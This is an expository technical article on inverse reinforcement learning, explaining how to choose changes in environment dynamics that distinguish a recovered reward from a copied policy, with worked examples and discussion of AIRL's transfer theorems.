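# Choosing changes in dynamics that tell a recovered reward from a copied policy

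## What is the test meant to tell apart?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, which may be another program or a person steering a robot arm. Inverse reinforcement learning, a part of this field, works backwards from the recordings to the expert's objective. Researchers hope the objective will transfer, so that the program could pursue it on a floor, in a body or in a building where the expert never worked. A program that has learned only the expert's movements may keep repeating them where they no longer help. To find out which a program has learned, researchers change the environment after training and see what still works.

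### States, rewards and four ways of learning from an expert

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in a state s (for a robot, the position and speed of every joint) and takes an action a (a torque at each motor). The dynamics, written T(s' | s, a), give the probability of each next state s'. Gravity, friction, the length of a leg and the place of a wall all belong to the dynamics. A reward r puts a number on each step, and the return adds up the rewards of a whole run, with later ones counting for less:

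return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the return. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. Which policy is optimal depends on both the reward and the dynamics, so a change in the dynamics can change the best action even when the reward stays the same.

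Behavioural cloning (BC) fits a policy to the recordings by supervised learning, with each state as the input and the expert's action as the label. As Ho and Ermon (2016) explain in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, its known weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake carries the learner into states that the recordings do not cover, where it makes larger ones.

Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, trains a discriminator to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and trains the policy to make the two indistinguishable. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the policy succeeds completely, the discriminator outputs one half for every pair, so it can't serve as a reward afterwards.

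*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The answer is never unique. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Every IRL method therefore needs a further assumption to choose among the rewards that fit.

AIRL, the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps GAIL's adversarial training but gives the discriminator a fixed form, D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)). The policy's action probability, π(a | s), is known, so the discriminator only has to learn the function f. The experimenter can then extract a reward from f and use it elsewhere.

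### Two hypotheses and an impostor

Suppose a learner trained on demonstrations from one environment, the source, performs there about as well as the expert. It may have copied the expert's policy, as a network that returns roughly the action the expert would have taken in each state. Or it may have recovered the expert's reward and learned to behave well by optimising that reward under the source dynamics. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the standard argument for wanting the reward, which it credits to Russell: even a slight change in the environment, such as a different level of transition noise, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward remains as transferable as before.

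A third possibility makes the test hard. An IRL method always outputs a function called a reward, but this function may be little more than the expert's policy in another form. For example, it rewards turning left at the first corner because the expert turned left there, and it would still do so if the left-hand passage were blocked. Fu and colleagues found this in several experiments with their own method. When they let the learned reward depend on the action as well as the state, it simply encouraged mimicking the expert, even after they changed the environment.

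McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* for rewards learned from human preferences between pairs of recorded clips. They argue that if such a reward is useful only to the policy trained alongside it, the method has learned a policy, and the reward was at most a training aid.

### Why scores in the source environment cannot decide

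Fu and colleagues also compared AIRL with GAIL on four standard simulated control tasks, in the environment where the expert had demonstrated. Each method received 50 demonstrations, and its score is the true reward it earned, averaged over five runs.

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, reward may depend on the action | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
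| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

On Ant, a four-legged robot that has to run forwards, GAIL scored 1358.7 and AIRL 1238.6. Only one of these methods yields a reusable reward, and the scores don't show which. The state-only version of AIRL came last of the three learners on every task except Pendulum, and on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it earned less than half as much as the other AIRL version. Yet its reward was the one that later carried over to an ant with two disabled legs. Anyone choosing a reward by its score in the source environment would have discarded it. On their project page, the three researchers liken this kind of evaluation to "testing on your training set".

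In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) also found that better imitation can come with a less transferable reward. When they replaced AIRL's policy-training algorithm with soft actor-critic, which is more efficient, imitation in the source environment improved markedly, but the recovered reward became worse for transfer. They recommended different algorithms for imitation and for recovering a transferable reward.

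A wrong reward can also produce good behaviour. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward network for a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal block in one of two corners. The network had access to the true reward values during training, which makes the problem much easier than IRL. Even so, it learned to output 1 when no goal block is visible and 0 when one is. This works in ordinary runs because the agent covers the block when it arrives. Policies trained on the learned reward and on the true one earned almost identical returns, both in the original grid and in a changed grid with goals in both corners, although the learned reward's outputs in the changed grid were badly wrong. Michaud and colleagues then describe a change that would expose the error, which is to add an object that deletes all goal blocks when the agent touches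 it. An agent maximising the learned reward would go straight to that object. A change is therefore useful as a test only if the hypotheses imply different behaviour under it.

### The protocol

In outline the experiment has seven steps.

1. Train an expert on the true reward in the source environment and record demonstrations. The learner receives the demonstrations and not the reward.
2. Train the learner in the source environment. Keep its policy and, if the method yields one, its reward. Check that the policy scores close to the expert, since a copy that already fails at home proves nothing by failing elsewhere.
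3. Replace the dynamics T with new dynamics T' and leave the true reward alone. This gives the target environment.
4. Run the frozen copy: put a policy imitated in the source environment, usually by BC or GAIL, into the target environment with no further training.
5. Re-optimise: hold the learned reward fixed and train a new policy on it in the target environment, from random starting weights.
6. Train an oracle, a policy that learns in the target environment on the true reward.
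7. Run a policy that picks its actions at random.

The experimenter scores every arm on the true reward. The learned reward is only the training signal in step 5, and a high score on it would show only that the training had worked.

Fu and colleagues followed this scheme for a maze whose wall moves between training and test, and for the ant with the disabled legs. They used GAIL to train the frozen copy. They reported a random policy's score for the ordinary benchmarks but not for these two transfer tasks, which makes the transfer scores harder to interpret because a random policy doesn't always score near zero. On the unaltered Ant, for example, it scored −108.1, so a result slightly below zero there is poor but still better than random.

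The new policy in step 5 has to start from scratch because judging a reward by the policy trained alongside it can make the reward seem to improve when it is getting worse at training new policies. McKinney and colleagues showed this on Half-Cheetah. They learned rewards with training budgets of different sizes, ten times for each budget, and then trained five fresh policies on each finished reward. A larger budget raised the true return of the policy trained alongside the reward but lowered that of the fresh policies. They suspect that the better-trained companion policy supplied mostly high-scoring clips, so the reward network saw too little of the clumsy behaviour that every new policy starts with.

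Michaud and colleagues note that when a policy trained on a learned reward fails, it is often unclear whether the reward was wrong or the training algorithm just did not find a good policy. If the oracle succeeds with the same algorithm and the same amount of training, the task is feasible under the new dynamics and the algorithm can learn it, so the learned reward is the more likely cause of the failure.

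For a change that defeats the old behaviour but leaves the task achievable, the hypotheses predict the following.

| Arm | Learner holds the expert's policy | Learner holds the expert's reward | Learned reward pays for old actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's policy, source | High | High | High |
| Frozen copy, target | Low | Low | Low |
| Re-optimised policy, target | No reward to train on | High, near the oracle | Low; the old behaviour returns |
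| Oracle, target | High | High | High |
| Random policy, target | Low | Low | Low |

Only the re-optimised policy's score differs between the columns. The frozen copy scores low in all of them, even for a learner with the right reward, because it was trained under the old dynamics. The experiment includes it to measure the change in dynamics. If the frozen copy does well in the target environment, the change was too small, and a good score from the re-optimised policy is then no evidence that the reward is right.

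### Why a surviving copy shows so little

The frozen copy may not fail as predicted. A policy maps states to actions, and one that responds to the current state corrects for many disturbances without containing a goal.

Suppose a cart should stay at the middle of a track, and a copied policy moves it back by half its distance from the middle at each step. In the source environment, the distance therefore halves at every step. In the test environment, a steady wind also pushes the cart one unit to the right per step. The policy does not take wind as an input, but its correction grows as the cart drifts, and the cart settles two units off centre, where the correction cancels the push. If success means staying within three units of the middle, the copied policy passes without retraining. In a wind twice as strong, the cart settles at four units and the policy fails, whereas a policy trained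 afresh on a reward for being at the middle could learn to compensate for the wind and keep the cart there. The copied policy's pass in the lighter wind is an example of policy robustness, and it occurs only because the policy responds to the cart's position and the success criterion is wide enough.

Real machines behave in much the same way. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes a walking policy trained in simulation with ground friction varying between 0.6 and 1.0. Without retraining, the robot crossed concrete, asphalt, pebbles, grass and sand without falling. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) reports driving policies that cope with sudden ice patches in simulation. Those given no surface label had to rely on physical feedback such as sideways velocity and rate of turn, which made them drive more cautiously and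 robustly.

How well a copied policy copes with changed dynamics can depend on parts of the machine that have nothing to do with what it learned from the expert. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT*, trained an imitation policy to pick up and put down a 2.5 kg dumbbell with a robot arm. It succeeded in 18 of 25 attempts with that dumbbell and in none with a 5 kg one. They then added a low-level controller that estimates the unexpected load from the joint torques and compensates for it. With demonstrations at 2.5 kg only, the arm now managed the 5 kg dumbbell in 21 of 25 attempts. They never inferred a reward, but someone who saw only the last result might well have thought the arm had learned what the task was for.

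A copied policy can even do better than a recovered reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) gave several methods 100 expert trajectories each in small, randomly generated environments and tested them under 1,000 unseen dynamics. They measured the worst shortfall from the best attainable score, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. When the training environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, the shortfall was 18.18 for IRL from a single environment and 15.05 for behavioural cloning from a single environment. It was 4.91 for RIME, which imitates experts from several environments and deploys one policy everywhere. IRL beat RIME only when IRL also learned from several environments, which reduced its shortfall to 2.86. The single environment had left parts of the reward undetermined, and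 policies optimised for the new dynamics acted on those parts too.

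## When does a change in the dynamics make the old behaviour fail?

A frozen copy can lose points in a new environment simply because the task has become harder for every policy. It can also keep all its points while a much better behaviour has become available. The experimenter therefore has to compare its score with the best score possible under the new dynamics. Write J(π, T) for the expected true return of a policy π under dynamics T, π_E for the expert's policy, and J*(T) for the highest expected return that any policy can reach under T. Then

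regret of the frozen copy = J*(T') − J(π_E, T')

The regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the old policy is still optimal from the starting state. A test designer starts with the old policy and looks for an environment where its regret is large. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, instead start with a target environment and look for a policy that makes the same kind of regret small.

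The change must produce a large regret and also leave the oracle able to succeed at the task. Suppose a robot must cross a room, and on the new floor it falls over after one metre with the copied gait and after three metres with the best gait. The regret is positive, but a learner with the right reward would also fail, and its failure would look much like a copy's.

Nobody can compute J*(T') exactly for a walking robot, so the oracle's score serves as an estimate. The oracle's training may not reach the best policy, in which case the oracle's score minus the copy's understates the regret. On the ant with two disabled legs, Fu and colleagues' oracle scored 315.5 and the frozen GAIL copy scored −58.8, so the regret was probably at least 374. The copy had been near-optimal on the unaltered ant, so poor imitation can't explain the gap.

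### The condition for the old policy to stay optimal

In a small problem the experimenter can check a proposed change before training anything. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Their condition applies to a finite number of states, a policy that picks one action in each state, and a reward that depends only on the state:

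(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

R is the vector of rewards, one per state. P_π is the matrix whose row for each state gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes the policy's action. P_a is the same matrix for an agent that takes action a in every state. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. The inequality must hold in every state.

The right-hand part of the condition, (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, is the list of state values V, where a state's value is the expected return from following the policy from there. A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, and the inverse always exists because γ is below 1. Expanding it gives R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, which is the reward now, plus the discounted expected reward one step later, and so on.

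The condition then becomes P_πV ≥ P_aV. The left side is the expected value of the next state if the agent takes the policy's action, and the right side is the same expectation if it takes action a once and then returns to the policy. The current state's reward drops out because the agent receives it either way. If rewards also depended on the action, as they do when a robot is penalised for the torque it uses, the condition would have to include the difference in immediate reward.

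*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) derives the formula from the Bellman optimality condition, the standard result that a policy is optimal if no single deviation from it in any state increases the expected return. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) points out that the condition is both necessary and sufficient. Two policies can tie, and according to *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the condition's inequalities hold strictly if and only if the policy is the only optimal one.

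Researchers normally use the condition to find R from known dynamics and a known policy. To design a test, the experimenter keeps R and the expert's policy fixed and puts the new dynamics into P_π and P_a. The old policy is still optimal if every inequality still holds, so a useful change must break at least one. This check is quick for small problems. One example by Zhu and colleagues is a 16-by-16 grid with five actions. Each of its 256 states has four alternatives to the policy's action, which gives 1,024 inequalities. Their solver found a reward satisfying all of them in 1.65 seconds, and checking a known reward is easier than finding one.

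A broken inequality doesn't guarantee any regret, however. Suppose the new dynamics swap two doors in a side room, so that the old policy would now take the wrong one. The condition fails in that room, but if the best route never goes there, nothing is lost. The performance difference lemma, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) credits to Kakade and Langford, makes this exact. For a state-only reward it gives

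regret = γ/(1 − γ) × average of [(P_a − P_π)V](s)

Here V is the old policy's value under the new dynamics, and a is the action the best new policy takes in state s. The average is over the states the best new policy visits, with earlier visits weighted more heavily. The bracket is the quantity in Ng and Russell's condition with its sign reversed, so the regret measures how badly the change breaks the condition along the path the agent should now take.

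### Two routes to a goal

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left route reaches the goal in 4 steps and the right route in 6. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the run ends at the goal or after 50 steps. Rewards are not discounted, and once the agent enters a route it can only move forward. The expert and the copied policy both go left.

If the left route becomes slippery, each attempted step succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Each step then takes 1/p attempts on average, so the left route takes 4/p attempts. Other changes put a wall across the entrance to one or both routes, or shorten the right route.

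| Change | Old policy's cost | Best possible cost | Regret | Margin at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source environment) | 4 | 4 | 0 | +2 |
| Left moves succeed with probability 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| Left moves succeed with probability 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Wall across the left route | 50 | 6 | 44 | −44 |
| Right route shortened to 2 steps | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Walls across both routes | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

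The last column is Ng and Russell's comparison at the fork, the only place where the agent has a choice. On the route where left moves succeed half the time, an agent that tries to go left is equally likely to stay at the fork, with an expected 8 steps left to take, or to move one step along, with 6 left, for an average of 7. After going right, it would have 5 left. Going left, the old action, is therefore worse by 2, so the margin is −2. The best new policy passes the fork once and makes no other decision, so the shortfall there equals the whole regret.

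The copy's cost alone is a poor basis for ranking these changes. Under mild slipping it rises from 4 to 5, although left is still the best choice. When the right route becomes shorter, it stays at 4, although the copy now takes twice as long as necessary. With both routes closed, it jumps to 50, but the regret is zero because every other policy fails too.

Closing both routes also shows a limit of the condition. From the fork, either action leaves the agent where it is with 49 step penalties still to come, so the margin is zero and the inequality holds. The condition alone therefore can't distinguish a task that has become impossible from one in which the old behaviour is still best. The oracle's score can, because the oracle reaches the goal under mild slipping but not when both routes are closed.

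The slippery route can also show where the old behaviour stops being best. Left and right are equally good when 4/p = 6, at p = 2/3. Above that value the regret is zero, however much the copy slips. Below it the regret is 4/p − 6, which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.25. The 50-step limit barely matters at p = 0.5, where the chance of not finishing in time is about two in a hundred billion, but it does matter at very low p, and the regret approaches 44, the value for a wall, as p falls towards zero. The expert therefore prefers the left by some margin, and a change must overcome that margin before it can tell a recovered reward from a copied policy. Komanduru and Honorio bound how far such margins can move when the transition probabilities shift a little, which is useful for changes in gravity or friction.

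### Too mild, suboptimal, infeasible, unsolvable

The example contains four classes of change. A change is too mild if the old policy is still optimal, as on the slightly slippery route. It makes the old behaviour suboptimal if that behaviour still reaches the goal but another policy now does better, as with heavy slipping or the shorter right route. It makes the old behaviour infeasible if the agent can no longer follow the old path or make the old movement. It makes the task unsolvable if no policy can reach the goal. Only the suboptimal and infeasible classes have both positive regret and an oracle that succeeds.

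For both of their transfer tasks, Fu and colleagues chose changes that made the old behaviour impossible. In the maze, the agent had to go round a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test, so the path it had learned was blocked. In the other task, they shrank and disabled two front legs of an ant, so it could not repeat its old gait.

The difference between infeasible and suboptimal behaviour also matters when deciding what a robot can learn from demonstrations by a robot with a different body. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021) proposes a score for how likely it is that the imitator can perform a given demonstration. The paper acknowledges that this score does not account for demonstrations that are feasible but suboptimal for the imitator, which arise especially when the demonstrator is the more restricted of the two.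 Shortening the right route produces this situation, since the new environment offers an option that the expert never had. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (2021) considers both feasibility and optimality. In one of its settings, some of the demonstrations for an arm with three degrees of freedom come from an arm with seven. It scores optimality across these differences in dynamics, whereas earlier work had assessed it only under the demonstrator's own dynamics.

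The class of a change can depend on the time limit as well as the physics. With a limit of 5 steps instead of 50, the expert could still reach the goal in the source environment, but a wall across the left route would make the task unsolvable, because the right route takes 6 steps. With a limit of 200 steps, the same wall would produce a regret of 194. The size of the regret under an infeasible change therefore means little by itself, and the experimenter should report the oracle's and the copy's scores alongside it.

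Making a change more severe can reduce the regret. Suppose the wall stays across the left route and the right route grows from 6 steps to 45. The copy still fails completely and takes 50 steps, but the best policy now takes 45, so the regret drops from 44 to 5. The goal is now barely within reach, and a training run on the correct reward could easily miss it.

"Behaviour" can also mean either the expert's actions or the path they produced. In a grid world that Lazzati and Metelli use for their simulations, the target environment reverses the arrow actions, so the action for moving left moves the agent right. If the actions at the fork are reversed in the same way, the copy chooses "left", travels along the right route and receives a penalty of 6 instead of 4, a regret of 2. But an agent can still follow the old path by choosing "right". After retraining, a learner that had memorised the path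 would take it again and score as well as a learner that had inferred the goal. The frozen copy's regret therefore shows that the old actions are no longer best, but not that the old path is no longer best. A wall across the left route rules out both the old actions and the old path.

### Why a blocked route is clearer and a worse route is finer

With the wall in place, the copy gets a penalty of 50 in every run, and an agent that takes the right route gets a penalty of 6. One run of each is enough to tell them apart, and a record of whether the agent reached the goal would work as well as a score. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a finite-horizon form of the performance difference lemma, which here adds up how much worse each of the copy's actions is than the best action at that moment. Each of the copy's first 44 attempts to pass the wall adds one unit, and the last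 six add nothing. With six steps left, the right route would use all six, and with fewer left it can't reach the goal, so the penalty is the same whichever way the agent turns. Luck can't help the copy here, and neither can the kind of feedback that kept the cart near the middle of its track, because no number of further attempts will get the copy through the wall.

Heavy slipping makes the copy's failure harder to detect. At p = 0.5, the copy reaches the goal in 6 steps or fewer in about 34% of runs, which is at least as good as an agent on the right route. Its step count has a standard deviation of about 2.8 across runs, which is larger than the regret of 2, so the experimenter has to average over many runs. With 100 runs, the standard error of the mean falls to about 0.28 and the difference is clear. Success rate would still not distinguish the two agents, because both reach the goal almost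 every time.

The experimenter learns less about what the learner wants by blocking the left route than by making it slippery, though. Once the left is blocked, an agent will go right if it prefers reaching the goal to standing still, whatever penalty it puts on each step. When the left is slippery, its choice depends on that penalty, because it has to weigh a short, unreliable route against a long, reliable one. Under the true reward it should switch routes at p = 2/3. If the right route is changed to n steps, it should switch at p = 4/n, which is 0.8 for five steps and 0.5 for eight, so each length gives another prediction to check. An agent whose learned reward penalised every step on the right by 1.2 would still go right when the left was blocked, but on the slippery path it would switch too late, at about 0.56 instead of 0.67.

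Mistakes of this kind reduce the return very little near the switching point. At p = 0.6, an agent that wrongly goes left loses 6.67 in reward on average instead of 6. Imperfect training could easily cause a shortfall that size, so a small shortfall there doesn't by itself show that the reward is wrong. It is better to record which route the re-optimised policy takes, and to check that the oracle, with the same training, changes routes at the calculated switching point.

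## When does a correct reward survive the change?

A reward learned in one environment may fail after a change in dynamics, even if the change makes the copied policy fail and leaves the task achievable. Rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well in the source environment can lead to different policies in the target. Researchers have therefore looked for conditions under which every reward that fits the demonstrations also works in other environments.

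### Why one environment leaves the reward ambiguous

The best-known ambiguity is potential shaping. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of every step from s to s'. Over a run, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy. Fu and colleagues cite a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell that, without knowledge of the dynamics, no other kind of addition is sure to preserve the optimal policy. Given only optimal behaviour, an IRL method therefore can't tell a reward from its shaped versions.

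Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived every reward that fits a given expert under known dynamics. They assume the expert is soft-optimal, meaning that it maximises the reward plus λ times the entropy (randomness) of its choices. Such an expert takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so its choice frequencies show how much better one action is than another. An expert that always took the best action would show only which action was best. At the fork with a 4-step route on the left and a 6-step route on the right, a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1 would go right in about 12% of runs, which implies that the right route is worse by 2.

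Choose any function v of the state. The expert's policy π is then soft-optimal for the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s' | s, a) v(s')

where the sum runs over next states s', and no reward outside this family fits. With 16 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 64 numbers. The four action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 48 independent numbers. The other 16 are the values of v, one per state, and the demonstrations say nothing about them.

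The formula also requires knowing the expert's policy in every state, but demonstrations constrain the policy only in states the expert reaches, as Lazzati and Metelli point out. If the expert at the fork always goes left, the demonstrations show only that the right route has a total penalty of at least 4. A learned reward could therefore assign a penalty of 20 to each of the right route's five cells and still fit. If a wall then closes the left route, going round has a total penalty of 101 under this reward, while standing at the wall until the 50 steps run out has a penalty of only 50, so a policy trained on it would stay at the wall. For a room that no action could reach in the source environment, the demonstrations don't even set a lower limit on the penalty.

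### The advantage reward at a blocked wall

This kind of failure can happen even when there are no unreached states. Suppose the learner knows exactly how much better left is than right and has stored the source advantage as its reward. At the fork, left earns 0 and right earns −2. Each route has only one action, so every later step earns 0. If a wall then blocks the entrance to the left route, pushing left forever earns 0 and going round earns −2. A policy trained afresh on this reward therefore stays at the wall, as the frozen copy does.

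The advantage is a shaped version of the true reward. Let Φ be minus the number of steps to the goal in the source environment. Φ is −4 at the fork, −3 in the first cell on the left and −5 in the first cell on the right. Going left then earns −1 − 3 + 4 = 0, and going right earns −1 − 5 + 4 = −2. These sums use the cell each action led to in the source environment. The experimenter could instead compute the shaping from the cell the agent actually reaches. Pushing against the wall leaves the agent at the fork, so each push then earns −1 − 4 + 4 = −1.

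| Reward used for re-optimisation | Push left for 50 steps | Go round | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, −1 per step | −50 | −6 | Goes round |
| Source advantage, stored per state and action | 0 | −2 | Stays at the wall |
| Same shaping, computed from the actual next state | −50 | −2 | Goes round |

Shaping alone is therefore harmless. The stored advantage fails because it incorporates the old transitions. Its entries are all at most 0 and the old policy's action always earns 0, so the old policy is optimal for it under any dynamics. The same happens in the soft-optimal case. Setting v to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula removes the dynamics T and leaves the reward λ log π. The expert's old policy is optimal for it in every environment, so re-optimising the reward with the same entropy bonus reproduces the frozen copy.

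AIRL learns this reward if nothing restricts its function f. Fu and colleagues show that the best f is then log π, which equals the expert's advantage, and they describe it as "heavily entangled" with the training environment. Cao and colleagues recall, however, that Ng and co-workers proved that shaping with the actual next state is harmless in every Markov decision process, not only the one that produced the demonstrations. Fu and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that some change in the dynamics will always break shaped rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Their argument does hold for their example, r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s), because T(s, a) is the next state under the old dynamics. An experimenter whose learned reward takes the next state as input should therefore give it next states from the target environment, rather than average over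 source transitions beforehand.

### What AIRL's theorems guarantee

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, if both rewards give the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. By their first theorem (5.1), the learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if both rewards depend only on the state, the learned reward reproduces the optimal policy in the source environment, and the source dynamics are decomposable.

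The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

1. Two rewards r and r' give the same soft-optimal policy when their action values differ only by some function f(s) of the state. An action's value here is the expected return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards.
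2. Putting this difference into the Bellman equation gives r'(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s')] − f(s), which must hold for every action.
3. Neither reward depends on the action, so the expected value of f(s') can't depend on it either. Fu and colleagues conclude that f has the same value in all the states that can follow s.
4. The links carry this equality from state to state until f is constant everywhere. The two rewards then differ only by a constant.

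Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which policy is best if all runs last equally long. At the fork, runs differ in length because they end at the goal. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes it from −1 to 1, and an agent would stay at the wall to collect that reward 50 times. The experimenter can prevent this by giving every run the same length, so that an agent at the goal stays there and keeps receiving that state's reward, including the constant.

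The third step is sound for deterministic dynamics but not for random ones, because two actions can give the same average of f over next states even when f differs between those states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment with two states in which every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 and to state 1 otherwise. The states are linked, so the dynamics count as decomposable. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Since the expert's actions don't affect the next state, it chooses at random, and a reward with the opposite sign fits its behaviour exactly. That reward is also state-only, but an agent that optimizes it goes to the wrong state once the dynamics change so that actions affect the next state.

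Cao and colleagues also noticed the gap and replaced the condition with an exact one. If the expected next value of f is the same under all actions in each state, then f must be constant. To test this, the experimenter subtracts one action's transition matrix from each of the others and checks that constant vectors are the only ones that all the differences map to zero. Linked states are enough if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state has as many independent actions as possible next states.

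Very simple environments like the fork can fail the test. Nothing leads back to the fork, so it isn't linked to any other cell. Suppose the reward is +1 at the fork and −1 in every other cell. Going left earns −2 and going right −4, the same difference as before, so behaviour in the source environment doesn't change. At the wall, though, each push now earns +1, and a re-optimised policy pushes 50 times for +50 instead of going round for −4. Although this reward is state-only and every demonstration starts at the fork, the demonstrations don't determine the reward there, because the expert always leaves at once and can't come back. If the expert could have waited there in the source environment, a reward of +1 would have made it wait for ever, so the demonstrations would have ruled that reward out. Fu and colleagues mention the same remedy, letting the agent stay where it is in every state.

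Their second theorem (5.2) states the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. The proof uses a start state S with two actions, a and b, which lead to states A and B respectively. Passing through A gives a reward of +1 and passing through B gives −1, after which the agent returns to S. A reward that gives +1 for action a and −1 for action b produces the same optimal policy. If the experimenter then swaps the destinations, an agent trained on that reward keeps choosing a and repeatedly visits B. The example rules out rewarding actions in this way, but not rewards that depend on the next state. Shaping computed from the actual next state is a counterexample to the theorem as stated.

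AIRL applies the first theorem by splitting its learned function into f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s). The experimenter keeps g as the reward, and h is meant to absorb the shaping. If the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum g equals the true reward and h equals the optimal value function, each up to a constant.

Fu and colleagues tested this in small random environments with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The agent starts in state 1 and receives a reward of 1 for any action it takes in state 0. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward could depend only on the state, and a shaped advantage when it could also depend on the action. They then drew new transition probabilities and optimised a policy for each learned reward. The state-only reward led to optimal performance,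 but the state-action reward led to performance only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

The poor result is roughly what one would expect from a reward that rebuilds the old policy, since the old actions are unrelated to the new best ones after the dynamics are redrawn at random. The good result comes from a very favourable case, because the true reward was state-only by construction and random transition probabilities almost surely satisfy the exact condition of Cao and colleagues.

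### A rank condition that is too weak

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider decomposability overly restrictive and hard to verify. They propose to check a single matrix instead. Let P be the optimal policy's transition matrix, averaged over the actions that policy takes. Their condition is

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. They assume a state-only true reward and a discount factor close to 1. Under this condition, they argue, AIRL's reward equals the true one up to a constant.

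The derivation averages the equation in step 2 of AIRL's proof over the expert's actions. This gives b = (γP − I)f, where b is the difference between the learned and the true reward. If the rank is |S| − 1 and γ approaches 1, only a constant f makes the right-hand side zero. But b need not be zero, and any other f gives a different b and so another wrong reward. The averaging also removes the requirement that the equation hold for each action separately, which AIRL's proof depends on.

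A designer can't rely on the rank condition to show that a reward will transfer. The fork has ten cells, including the goal, and the expert's policy leads from every cell to the goal, where the agent stays. The rank of P − I is 9, which meets the condition, but the reward with +1 at the fork fits the demonstrations and fails at the wall. The two-state environment of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also meets the condition.

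Zhang and colleagues argue that large environments nearly always satisfy the condition. They treat the unknown transition probabilities as random, with every distribution over next states equally likely, and prove that all but one of the singular values of P − I approach 1 as the number of states grows. They found the same pattern in simulations with 900 and 2,500 states. This prior lets an agent jump from any state to almost any other in one step, whereas an agent in a maze can only move to a neighbouring cell. When they set some probabilities to zero to represent a barrier, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barrier widened. They infer that poor transfer comes from the training algorithm rather than AIRL's design. That may be true in some cases, but the rank argument doesn't establish it.

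### Demonstrations from two environments

A learner that sees the same expert under two different dynamics does not need to assume that the true reward is state-only. Cao and colleagues prove that two soft-optimal experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant, provided that their environments are "value-distinguishing". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this condition fails, and the reward stays ambiguous, if one shaping in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaped reward. The learner then cannot distinguish that reward from the original.

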